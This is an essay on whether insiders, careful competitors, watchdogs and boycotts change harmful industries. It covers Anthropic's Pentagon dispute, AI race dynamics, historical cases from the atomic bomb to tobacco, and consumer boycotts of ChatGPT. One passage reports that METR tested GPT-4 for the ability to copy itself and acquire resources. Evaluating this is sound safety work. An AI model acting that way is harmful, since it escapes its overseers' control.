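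The federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon. In April it declined to suspend the second designation, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company during a military conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing work the contract allowed, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

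The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. When the appeals court decided, Lin's ruling still blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider order to contractors. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, and they had not decided by 20 November. That day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that they would probably agree to, because the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

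The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

### What the refusal changed

The refusal was expensive. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The loss so far may be smaller, because the California district court described losses of this size as what Anthropic feared would happen if the measures took full effect. Some customers also moved to Claude in support. Even so, Anthropic couldn't have known in February that the courts or its customers would help, so the refusal is strong evidence that its leaders will sometimes risk a lot of money for a principle.

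It is much weaker evidence that a careful company can set standards for the industry. The Pentagon replaced Claude in most of its classified work in about seven months, and OpenAI, xAI and Google all agreed to supply it. Google's contract mentions both of Anthropic's limits, but in a much weaker form. If Hegseth was right that other suppliers had never raised these concerns, that wording might not exist without Anthropic.

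The punishment may also have discouraged others from refusing. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. Constantin describes a presidential memo from June that required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on. The dispute with Anthropic may have prompted the memo, in which case the refusal left suppliers with less control than before.

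Being at the frontier helped Anthropic survive. Officials kept talking to the company because they wanted its Mythos model, and a weaker company might have had to give in. This supports Karnofsky's view that a careful company needs to stay competitive, but staying competitive also speeds up the race.

### What another competitor costs

Suppose AI has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a new company's example leads its rivals to adopt safeguards that reduce this to 18 per cent. Suppose also that each month by which dangerous AI arrives sooner adds half a percentage point, because there is less time to prepare. The new company then does more good than harm only if the competition it creates brings dangerous AI forward by less than four months. Nobody knows the real numbers, but one episode suggests the competitive effect can be large.

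Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude by spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before releasing it. That autumn, OpenAI's leaders heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot and hurried out their own because they didn't want to be second, as Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023). That chatbot, ChatGPT, set off a race among the biggest technology companies. OpenAI would surely have released a chatbot eventually, but competition from Anthropic led it to release one sooner, even though Anthropic was being careful and had released nothing.

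Anthropic later became less cautious about leading. Some early investors, including Dustin Moskovitz, reportedly left talks with Amodei believing that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Employees have said that this was never a formal commitment. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it outperformed competing models on most of the common tests.

The Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed Anthropic to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready. On 24 February 2026, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, the company replaced this with a promise to delay development only if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic gave up this limit, which could have made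 it fall behind, in the same week that it kept another that could lose it customers.

OpenAI had already made a similar exception. In April 2025 it said it might relax its own safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Critics say that each company can now cite the others' recklessness to justify its own speed. In 2015 Altman was worried about Google, and by 2020 Amodei's group no longer trusted OpenAI. Coxon found the same reasoning among Anthropic's staff in 2026. Each of these worries may have been reasonable, but every company founded on them gave the others another competitor to worry about. It also made the first premise, that somebody will build the technology anyway, more true.

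If a company speeds up only because of its rivals, it should support laws that would slow them all down. Anthropic's record on such laws is mixed. In 2024 it asked California to weaken a safety bill, SB 1047, by removing penalties for companies that had not yet caused harm, and said only after the bill was amended that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed the state's milder transparency law. Amodei's proposals of autumn 2026 go further than that law, but not as far as a pause.

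### Founding a watchdog instead

People who leave an AI company can also start an organisation that examines the industry without competing in it. Beth Barnes, a safety researcher, left OpenAI and later built a team to test AI models for dangerous abilities. The team was part of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, who had also left OpenAI. In early 2023 it tested versions of GPT-4 before the model's release to see whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources, and found that it could not do so effectively. The team became a separate organisation, METR, later that year.

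METR has had a lot of influence for an organisation that sells no AI. It deserves some of the credit for Anthropic's scaling policy, the best example of a standard that rivals copied, and even OpenAI has agreed to let METR test its models. Those tests might help companies improve their models, but METR hasn't created another chatbot for OpenAI to compete with.

Its weakness is that it depends on the companies for access. It couldn't make OpenAI adopt a scaling policy or give its staff access, and OpenAI promised evaluators more access only after Anthropic had. Watchdogs may therefore achieve more when at least one leading company is willing to go first. That is a reason for one careful company to exist, but it doesn't show that the next person to leave should join it or found another.

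Internal records from rival companies would help most in choosing between the two. If OpenAI's managers adopted safeguards mainly because Anthropic had them, a careful competitor did more good than METR's role suggests. If they were responding to governments and evaluators, founders could have achieved much the same from outside. The records would also need to show whether any copied safeguard delayed a release, and how often managers brought a release forward because of Anthropic. Companies rarely publish such records voluntarily. Altman's 2015 email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and further lawsuits may be the most likely way to get the rest.

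## Weapons, nuclear power, tobacco and oil: what insiders changed

Historians of older industries have much of the kind of evidence that AI companies keep private. They can read the US Army's wartime files on the atomic bomb and millions of pages of tobacco company documents. Enough time has also passed to see which concessions lasted.

### The atomic bomb: a quiet exit and two appeals

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the Allied effort to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its own bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave the laboratory at Los Alamos and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.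 Holdren's *Retrospective* describes him as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

Security officers had compiled a dossier accusing Rotblat of spying for the Soviets. Their chief conceded that it was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving, so his colleagues could learn nothing from his departure. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) found that his papers contradict parts of his account, so its details deserve some caution.

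Rotblat also described why others with doubts had stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

Some of those who stayed did object. In June 1945, a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck, warned that other countries could have atomic bombs within ten years and that a surprise attack on Japan would make it harder to agree on controls. It asked the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945, *The Franck Report*). But on 1 June, ten days before Franck's committee finished its report, a separate committee advising the government had recommended an attack without warning.

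Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide to Secretary of War Henry Stimson falsely told him that Stimson was away, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Four senior physicists on the government's scientific panel, including Robert Oppenheimer, then rejected the proposal. *The Manhattan Project* explains that they thought no technical demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender.

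Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American bomb programme, wrote a petition to President Truman. His first draft opposed any use of the bomb. In the final version, *Szilard Petition* (Szilard, 1945), he asked Truman not to use the bomb on Japan until he had published detailed surrender terms and given the Japanese a chance to accept them. Sixty-nine people signed it in Chicago and 67 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the military then stopped it. Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to circulate it at Los Alamos.

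Szilard had to send the petition through official channels, so it went to Groves, who did not pass it to Stimson's office until August. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima. Few signers worked on weapons after the war. Some could not get security clearance and others no longer wanted to do the work, according to the same museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

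The United States would almost certainly have used the bomb even if Rotblat had stayed and Szilard had not written his petition. The project employed more than 100,000 people, so it could spare one physicist. Szilard dated the final petition 17 July 1945, the day after the first successful test, when the government no longer needed the scientists' help to carry out an attack. The scientists would have had more bargaining power in late 1944, while the bomb was unfinished, but Rotblat had to keep quiet then. Even at that point, a joint threat might have failed because many of his colleagues wanted to finish the bomb.

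Both groups had more influence after the war. Rotblat moved into medical physics and advanced radiotherapy, as Brown (2025) recounts in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*. He also helped create the Pugwash conferences in 1957, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Soviet records and interviews to argue that such contacts helped change Soviet policy on nuclear tests and missile defence.

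Leaving Los Alamos may have made Rotblat a more persuasive campaigner, but campaigning did not require leaving. Szilard and Eugene Rabinowitch, the main writer of the Franck Report, both stayed on the bomb project and later attended the first Pugwash conference. Rabinowitch also edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which grew out of Franck's committee. Other scientists who had stayed lobbied Congress in 1945 and 1946 to put atomic energy under civilian control, and won. By then they were free to speak and had allies in the Senate.

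### Three engineers leave General Electric

On 2 February 1976, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor resigned together from well-paid management jobs in General Electric's nuclear division in California and called in the press. Minor (1976) wrote to his manager that reactors and nuclear weapons endangered all life on the planet, and that he hoped his decision would make others in the industry stop and think.

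The engineers had decided in December to leave, and they planned the announcement with the head of a group campaigning for an anti-nuclear measure on California's June ballot. All four men belonged to the same foundation, which promoted reverence for life. According to TIME's *The San Jose Three*, GE said the engineers had never told management of any "broad concern" about nuclear power. But Committee to Bridge the Gap's *In Memoriam*, an obituary of Bridenbaugh by an allied campaign group, says he had first pressed GE, the regulator and the plants' operators to fix one design. These accounts could both be true, since he could have complained about one design without objecting to the whole industry.

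Within weeks the three were testifying to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose chairman had promoted nuclear power for two decades. Nader wrote in *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale* that a fourth engineer, who had just resigned from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was also due to appear. The committee's record of the hearings, *Investigation of charges relating to nuclear reactor safety* (1976), fills 1,797 pages.

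The engineers supported the ballot measure, Proposition 15, which would have limited existing plants to 60 per cent of their capacity unless the federal cap of $560 million on accident compensation was lifted or waived. Plants would later have had to cut output by a further 10 per cent a year unless two-thirds of the state legislature confirmed that reactors and waste storage were safe. Voters rejected the measure by 67.5 per cent to 32.5, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 15, Nuclear Power Plant Initiative (June 1976)*.

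Money was part of the reason. After a court struck down spending limits, utilities and manufacturers had $7 million to spend against the supporters' $1 million. The utility PG&E, which opposed the measure, concluded in *California's Proposition 15* that voters had found it too drastic and that the campaign for it was badly run. The resignations had not persuaded most Californians either. When the engineers left, TIME reported that the public had favoured nuclear power by more than three to one in a recent poll.

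But six days before the vote, the legislature passed three milder bills. They barred new plants until the federal government had identified a way to reprocess nuclear fuel and a proven way to dispose of high-level waste. They exempted existing plants and required a study of building reactors underground. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976) suggested that these bills may have convinced undecided voters that the harsher measure was premature.

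According to Bridenbaugh's obituary, the ballot campaign produced this law. That is plausible even though the measure lost, because lawmakers had a reason to offer voters something less drastic. The engineers probably deserve little of the credit. The measure was already heading for the ballot when they resigned, so the legislature would have faced much the same pressure without them, though with less publicity.

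The law has lasted for fifty years. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in 1983, surprising many observers (Environmental Law Reporter, 1983). In 2026 a state bill, AB 2647, would have exempted reactors with a federally licensed design. The exemption failed in April (Davis Vanguard, 2026), and lawmakers turned the bill into a study of advanced reactors (ExchangeMonitor, *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the revised bill into law that autumn.

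The law's effect on construction is less certain. It contributed to the cancellation of the Sundesert plant in 1978, but utilities across the country were also cancelling reactors because costs had risen and demand for electricity had slowed. Not everyone thinks that fewer reactors meant less harm. The bill's sponsor, Lisa Calderon, argued in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry* (2026) that the state now needs nuclear power for clean electricity.

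### The flaw in the Mark I

Bridenbaugh also had a more technical complaint about the Mark I containment, which he was responsible for reviewing. This structure surrounds some GE reactors and is supposed to hold in radioactive material during an accident. If a reactor lost its coolant, steam would rush into a pool of water below and could strain the structure more than its designers had allowed for. Bridenbaugh wanted some plants to shut while engineers completed their analysis, but GE and the utilities refused. "So I left", he told Today in 2011.

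The flaw was already known when he resigned. According to the NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*, engineers had found these forces while testing a newer design, and the owners of Mark I plants had formed a group to study them. In 1980 the NRC issued an order on the containments. Operators strengthened the pool's supports and added devices that spread the steam through the water, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

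The plants would therefore most likely have received similar repairs anyway, perhaps later. The engineers' testimony may have made it harder for the regulator to let the study drag on, but these accounts don't show that it did.

The regulator had already refused a much more expensive remedy. In 1972 Steven Hanauer, one of its safety experts, recommended that it stop licensing reactors with this type of containment. A superior, Joseph Hendrie, agreed with the idea but rejected it because it "could well mean the end of nuclear power", according to memos published by NIRS, an anti-nuclear group.

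In 2011 three Mark I reactors melted down at Fukushima, in Japan, after an earthquake and tsunami. Bridenbaugh said in ABC News' *Mark 1 Nuclear Reactor Design Caused GE Scientist To Quit In Protest* (2011) that he believed the flaws he had identified at the plant had been fixed, though the design was still somewhat more likely than others to fail in an accident.

### Tobacco: evidence that reached the courts

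The cigarette company Brown & Williamson dismissed Jeffrey Wigand, its head of research, in March 1993, after he had pushed for a safer cigarette and objected to a flavouring in pipe tobacco that he thought could cause cancer. He had signed an agreement not to disclose what he knew.

The first big leak came from Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the company. Williams secretly copied about 4,000 pages of the company's documents, and newspapers began to report on them in May 1994. In one of them, a 1963 memo, the company's top lawyer had written that it was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". Weeks before the newspaper reports, the heads of seven tobacco companies had told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

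Wigand could explain what such documents meant. He secretly advised the Food and Drug Administration and recorded an interview with CBS. In November 1995 he testified in Mississippi's lawsuit to make tobacco companies repay the cost of treating sick smokers. He said that Brown & Williamson's lawyers had altered scientific records and that the company used ammonia compounds to strengthen nicotine's effect.

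Brown & Williamson sued Wigand, and its investigators compiled a 500-page dossier on his character. The *Wall Street Journal* checked many of the accusations and found little support for the serious ones. The attack on his character also did not discredit the leaked memos, which the company's own staff had written.

For forty years the tobacco industry had beaten nearly every smoker who sued, largely by arguing that people chose to smoke. When the states sued, they could answer that their taxpayers had made no such choice. In November 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to accept limits on advertising. The other four states had already settled.

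Mississippi sued in May 1994, a year and a half before Wigand testified, so he did not start the litigation. Minnesota later used its own lawsuit to make the companies hand over tens of millions of pages, so much of the evidence would probably have come out without Williams or Wigand. But that took until 1998. The two men gave the states strong evidence years earlier, when it was unclear whether the states could win. Their evidence probably made the settlement earlier or larger.

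The settlement allowed companies to keep selling cigarettes. They passed on much of the cost by raising the price of a pack by about 45 cents almost immediately, and higher prices led some people to smoke less. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 25 per cent in 1997 to about 11 per cent in 2023, although taxes and indoor smoking bans also contributed.

### Shell after its critics left

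In February 2021 Shell said that its oil production had peaked and would fall by 1 or 2 per cent a year until 2030. Several executives in its clean energy business had left a few months earlier. The *Financial Times* reported that some managers had wanted Shell to move away from oil faster, but the executives who left did not protest publicly.

Caroline Dennett, an outside consultant who had run safety surveys for Shell for 11 years, ended her contract in May 2022 in an email to executives and about 1,400 staff. She accused Shell of causing "extreme harms" to the climate, wanted it to stop expanding oil and gas extraction, and urged employees to consider leaving. Shell replied that it was committed to reaching net zero emissions by 2050.

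Shell then moved back towards oil and gas. Its new chief executive, Wael Sawan, announced in June 2023 that oil production would stay level until 2030. That September two employees wrote an open letter asking him not to cut back on renewable energy, and the next month Shell announced job cuts in its low-carbon division. In 2024 it weakened its target for reducing the carbon intensity of the energy it sells and stepped back from new offshore wind projects. In March 2025 it announced a plan, still in place at the start of 2026, to increase total oil and gas production by about 1 per cent a year and sales of liquefied natural gas by 4 to 5 per cent.

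Shell would very probably have changed course whether Dennett and the executives stayed or left, although critics of exit might blame the departures for removing people who would have defended the earlier plan. Energy prices had jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine, and investors wanted higher returns from both Shell and BP, a similar company. BP also scaled back its planned production cut in 2023 and dropped it in 2025.

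In 2021 a Dutch court also sided with Shell's critics and ordered the company to cut emissions by 45 per cent by 2030. Shell appealed, and a higher court cancelled the order in 2024.

### Employees who stayed and won

The most successful campaign from within was about employee benefits rather than what companies sold. In the 1990s, gay and lesbian employees of large American companies organised networks to ask that their partners receive the same health insurance and other benefits as married colleagues' spouses. Few large companies offered these benefits to same-sex partners in 1990, but by 2006 more than half of those on the Fortune 500 list of the largest American companies did.

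The sociologist Nicole Raeburn studied the campaign in *Changing Corporate America from Inside Out* (2004). She surveyed 94 corporations, some with employee networks and some without, and interviewed activists and personnel managers. Most early adopters acted after a network pressed them. The networks shared information across companies, found sympathetic executives, and argued that equal benefits would help attract good staff. They could also show managers that few people enrolled and the cost was small at companies that had already made the change.

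Raeburn's comparison is better evidence than most stories about protest because it includes companies without networks, but it does not rule out other causes. A company with tolerant managers is more likely both to have a network and to grant its request. From 1997, San Francisco also required companies with city contracts to offer equal benefits, which gave many large employers a reason to change that did not depend on their staff. Once enough companies had changed, others copied them. *The Nixon-in-China Effect* (Briscoe and Safford, 2008) found that adoption by companies known for resisting activists was especially likely to make others follow.

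Most large companies would probably have offered these benefits eventually without the networks, as public opinion changed. But an employee whose partner needed health insurance in 1995 gained a great deal from getting it ten years sooner.

### Amazon's climate pledge

Amazon employees used similar methods on a matter closer to the company's business. In late 2018 a group of employee shareholders proposed that Amazon publish a climate plan. In April 2019 they wrote an open letter to the chief executive, Jeff Bezos, that more than 8,000 colleagues eventually signed. Shareholders rejected the proposal in May, with roughly 30 per cent in favour. The employees then announced a walkout for 20 September, calling for zero emissions by 2030 and an end to Amazon's special cloud computing services for oil and gas companies.

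On 19 September, Bezos promised that Amazon would reach net zero emissions by 2040 and announced an order for 100,000 electric vans, but he refused to stop selling cloud services to oil companies.

The timing suggests that the employees influenced at least the date of the announcement. But some of the pledge was already under way. That February, before the open letter, Amazon had invested in the vans' manufacturer and said it would make half of its shipments carbon neutral by 2030. Other technology companies were setting climate targets, so Amazon would probably have set one within a year or two anyway, though perhaps a less ambitious one.

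Amazon dismissed two of the campaign's leaders, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, in April 2020. By then they were also supporting warehouse workers who wanted better protection from Covid-19. Amazon said they had repeatedly broken internal policies. Tim Bray, a vice-president, resigned in protest, but Amazon did not reinstate them. Federal labour officials found that the dismissals were illegal retaliation, and in 2021 Amazon settled the case and agreed to pay the women's lost wages. The officials could act because the women had been organising over working conditions as well as climate policy.

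The pledge still stands, but Amazon's emissions have risen. Amazon reported 68.25 million tonnes for 2024, a third more than the 51.17 million it reported for 2019, although its emissions per dollar of sales fell. In 2023 it dropped its separate target for shipments. Amazon says it now buys enough renewable energy to match all the electricity it uses, but the employees' group disputes how much this reduces emissions at the power plants that supply its data centres. In November 2025, more than 1,000 employees signed a new letter warning that the company's rush to build AI was undermining its climate goals.

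### What the successes had in common

| Case | Main demand | New evidence | Outside power | Cost to the main business | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Demonstrate the bomb or warn Japan first | None that scientists could publish | None | High | No change |
| Mark I | Shut some plants during the review | Little, since the review had begun | Federal regulator | High for closure, lower for repairs | Repairs without the shutdown Bridenbaugh wanted |
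| California reactors | Restrict old and new plants | Little | Voters and legislature | High for the ballot measure, lower for the law | New plants barred, old ones exempt |
| Tobacco | Make the companies answer for what they knew | Thousands of pages and expert testimony | State lawsuits | High, but smokers paid much of it | Payments and advertising limits |
| Shell | Stop expanding oil and gas | None | A court order, later cancelled | Very high | Shell moved the other way |
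| Partner benefits | Equal benefits | Low costs at other companies | San Francisco, from 1997 | Very low | Widespread adoption |
| Amazon | Zero emissions by 2030 and no special services for oil companies | Little | None with power to compel | Low for a distant target, higher for losing customers | A 2040 target, with the oil contracts kept |

Cost to the organisation seems to best explain which demands insiders won. The best evidence comes from campaigns that won one demand and lost another, because the people and the organisation were the same and so can't explain the different results. Amazon accepted a climate target 21 years away but kept its oil customers. GE's reactors got stronger supports, but the industry would not shut them down while the analysis continued. California's lawmakers restricted future nuclear plants but left operating ones alone. In 2024, OpenAI responded to its critics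 by giving up its exit agreements, which did not require it to delay a product.

Tobacco is the main exception, because of the courts. No cigarette company would have agreed to pay billions of dollars at a scientist's request. The states could make refusing even more expensive, but they needed evidence from inside the companies to do it. Where a change would seriously damage the main business, insiders therefore probably do more good by helping a court or regulator than by appealing to managers. The Chicago scientists had no such ally. They could not legally tell the public that the bomb existed, and the officials they appealed to were the ones who wanted to use it.

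Making a demand narrow helps people see whether an organisation has met it, but does not ensure that it succeeds. Szilard's final petition was quite specific and still failed. Pressing for changes that are easy to make also tends to make less difference, because an organisation is most likely to grant those without pressure, and they often leave the harmful product unchanged.

These cases are also selected for their success. Writers remember Wigand because the tobacco companies lost, and they remember the employee campaigns against Google's Project Maven and Polaroid's sales to apartheid South Africa because those succeeded too. Suppose 400 groups of employees make narrow demands and 20 succeed, while 100 groups make broad demands and 5 succeed. The success rate is 5 per cent in both groups. But someone who studied only the 25 successes would find that 80 per cent had narrow demands, and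 might wrongly conclude that narrow demands are more likely to succeed.

Avoiding this error requires collecting the cases before knowing how they ended. Weisband and Franck did this for American officials by starting from a list of resignations and then checking who had protested. Nobody seems to have made an equivalent list of protests inside companies.

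## Consumer boycotts: lost sales, bad publicity and the campaign against ChatGPT

Researchers have a more complete list of consumer boycotts than of other tactics, because organizers have to announce a boycott to get customers to join. In the main American studies, about a quarter of boycotts won a concession. That is a high rate for people with no vote in the company, but the studies missed boycotts that attracted no attention and probably failed.

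### Two ways to put pressure on a company

A boycott can reduce a company's sales or damage its reputation. Suppose customers boycott a shoe company over conditions in its factories, and its sales fall by 2 per cent, from $1 billion a year to $980 million. If the company makes 30 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, it loses $6 million a year. Improving the conditions would cost $10 million a year, so the lost sales alone give it no financial reason to do so. But if bad publicity also drives away recruits and makes shops reluctant to stock the shoes, costing another $5 million a year, the total loss rises to $11 million and improving the conditions becomes cheaper.

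If lost sales matter most, we should expect companies to give way when their own customers object and can easily buy elsewhere. If reputation matters most, a company may also give way to people who never bought its products, as long as they attract enough attention. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017), the sociologist Brayden King gave the example of animal rights activists who boycott KFC. They can embarrass the company even though they were unlikely to buy its chicken anyway.

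Some boycotts do cut sales. Soule (2021), in *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?*, cites Fruit of the Loom, which lost $50 million in sales during a 2009 boycott over its closure of a Honduran factory. The company eventually agreed to rehire the workers. Many of the boycotters were universities that had licensed the company to make clothing with their names on it. A few dozen large customers can organise a boycott more easily than millions of shoppers, who have to remember it every time they shop.

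Lost sales achieve little if the sellers can't provide what the boycotters want. In 2003 Americans boycotted French wine because France opposed the invasion of Iraq. Phillip Leslie and Larry Chavis, whose research is described in Stanford GSB's *Would Boycotting BP Do Any Good?*, found that American sales of French wine fell by 26 per cent at the boycott's peak and by an average of 13 per cent over six months. French winemakers had no control over their country's foreign policy, which didn't change. Other economists, led by Orley Ashenfelter, doubted that the boycott had any effect on sales and attributed the fall to the usual slump after Christmas and a decline that had already begun.

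In *Consumer Boycotts* (1999), Monroe Friedman described how organisers had come to rely less on cutting sales and more on getting their criticism into the news. Evidence about which companies give in to boycotts suggests that this shift was sensible.

### How often companies give way

Friedman surveyed 90 American boycotts from 1970 to 1980. *Blacklisted Benefactors* (McDonnell and Werner, 2015) gives the success rate in his survey as 26 per cent, compared with 28 per cent in a 2008 study by King and 23 per cent among 203 companies in its own sample. The three rates are close, but King's data and McDonnell and Werner's come from nearly the same years and many of the same newspapers, so the two samples include some of the same boycotts.

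McDonnell and Werner counted a concession when a company acknowledged the boycotters' demands and publicly agreed to meet them, so they were counting promises, some of them small. In 2001, soon after Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition began a boycott, Toyota withdrew an advertisement showing a black man with the company's logo in gold on his tooth. It also announced that it would spend 35 per cent more with minority businesses, but withdrawing the advertisement alone would have counted as a concession.

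King said in Kellogg Insight's *The Insightful Leader* (2021) that companies were more willing to announce changes in consumer safety than to carry them out. Companies can also try to repair their reputation without conceding anything to the boycotters. For example, when a Christian group objected in 1990 to the television programmes Burger King sponsored, the company bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for traditional values. McDonnell and King found in *Keeping Up Appearances* that companies often respond to a boycott with more charitable and socially responsible activity.

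*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) is the largest study of boycotts and share prices, covering 133 boycotts that five national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. For 177 of the targeted companies, King measured the change in share price over two days, starting with the announcement. He compared this with the change expected from how the shares had moved with the market over the previous 239 days.

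On average, the shares ended 0.46 per cent below the expected price. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $46 million. But results varied so widely that many companies' shares must have risen. King suggested that a boycott over labour practices can even please investors by drawing attention to how cheaply a company operates.

Large companies lost more, and companies with plenty of spare cash lost less. Companies near the top of *Fortune*'s list of admired companies also lost less at first, but they attracted 4.4 times as much further coverage as companies not on the list. Boycotts by large organisations received about ten times as much further coverage as those by informal groups, and a celebrity's support roughly quadrupled it. But the average boycott received less than one further article in the next six months, so even these large ratios represent few articles. Neither the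 organisers' size nor celebrity support made a clear difference to the initial fall in share price.

Continued coverage seemed to hurt more. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), a summary of the study, reports a 0.7 per cent fall in share price for each further day of national coverage. In the study itself, the first additional report made little difference, but later ones did more damage. After the most heavily covered boycotts, a new report lowered the share price by nearly 3 per cent.

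Share prices can't show whether investors feared lost sales or a damaged reputation. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) instead examined which companies conceded, and found that they were more likely to when a boycott received a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation had recently fallen. This supports the idea that boycotts work mainly through publicity, though a company that has done something outrageous would probably attract more coverage and have more reason to change even without a boycott.

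McDonnell and Werner better isolated the effect of boycotts by matching each boycotted company with one of similar size and status in the same industry, then comparing how the two groups' political donations changed. In the quarter after a boycott, donations from committees linked to the boycotted companies fell by about 1.6 per cent relative to those from the matched companies' committees. The share of donations that politicians returned roughly doubled, though it remained small. Only boycotts covered in more than one newspaper article had a clear effect on returned donations. Almost none of the boycotts were about political donations, so the comparison shows that bad publicity can affect company activities that the boycotters never mentioned.

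By 2017 King thought that publicity might be becoming less effective, because activists of all kinds were announcing so many boycotts that companies might do better to wait for media attention to fade.

### When supporters buy more

Boycotts can also provoke the opposite reaction. In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, a food company with many Latino customers, praised President Trump at the White House. Critics called for a boycott, while Trump's supporters urged people to buy more of Goya's products, a response researchers call a "buycott".

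Posts and news stories about the Goya boycott far outnumbered those about the buycott, but the buycott had a larger effect on sales. Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu (2022), in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, found that Goya's sales rose by 22 per cent overall and by 56.4 per cent in heavily Republican counties. The overall increase disappeared within three weeks. Latino customers, who were Goya's most important buyers and tended to vote Democratic, did not significantly reduce their purchases.

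The Goya boycott had a modest effect for up to eight weeks in heavily Democratic counties, according to SciTechDaily. Many of the new buyers lived in Republican areas and did not keep buying the brand. Neither the boycotters nor the new buyers changed Goya's sales for long.

We can't tell from one company's experience how often this happens, but it is a good reason not to infer lost sales from the number of angry posts. The people posting may not be customers, and customers may not act on what they post.

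### Boycotts that newspapers ignore

All the samples of boycotts from 1990 onwards came from searches of national newspapers, so they left out any boycott that no national paper mentioned. King acknowledged this, but argued that boycotts without coverage had little chance of affecting a company. Sampling from newspapers is reasonable for studying how publicity works, but the results are a poor guide for someone about to start a boycott, who doesn't know whether anyone will report it.

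Suppose activists announce 1,000 boycotts. Newspapers report 200 of them, and 50 of those succeed. Of the 800 that newspapers ignore, 40 succeed. A researcher who searches the newspapers will find a success rate of 25 per cent, but the true rate is 90 out of 1,000, or 9 per cent. The overestimate is larger if reporters sometimes hear about a boycott only because the company gave in.

The studies can also miss successes, because a company may quietly change a policy when activists threaten a boycott, without any newspaper reporting it. But they also count concessions that companies would have made anyway, since they have no comparison group of companies that faced the same criticism without a boycott. The chance that an ordinary boycott changes a company's conduct is probably well below a quarter.

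### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

QuitGPT began in early 2026 with a complaint that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump group. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that some people joined because the American immigration agency ICE used an OpenAI model to screen job applicants' résumés. At that stage the organisers claimed about 17,000 pledges to cancel.

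The campaign grew much faster at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon, whose terms Anthropic had refused. The organisers set out their demands in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview by Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps technology workers disclose information. They wanted OpenAI's executives to stop all donations to Trump and to the technology industry's political groups, and the company to refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons.

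OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) recorded 1.5 million participants on 1 March. The organisers claimed more than 2.5 million within days and later 4.5 million. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) explains that the 2.5 million included people who had cancelled, people who had pledged to stop using ChatGPT and people who had shared news of the boycott on social media. None of these totals is a count of cancelled subscriptions. The organisers estimated that they had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations, a figure Psst.org did not verify.

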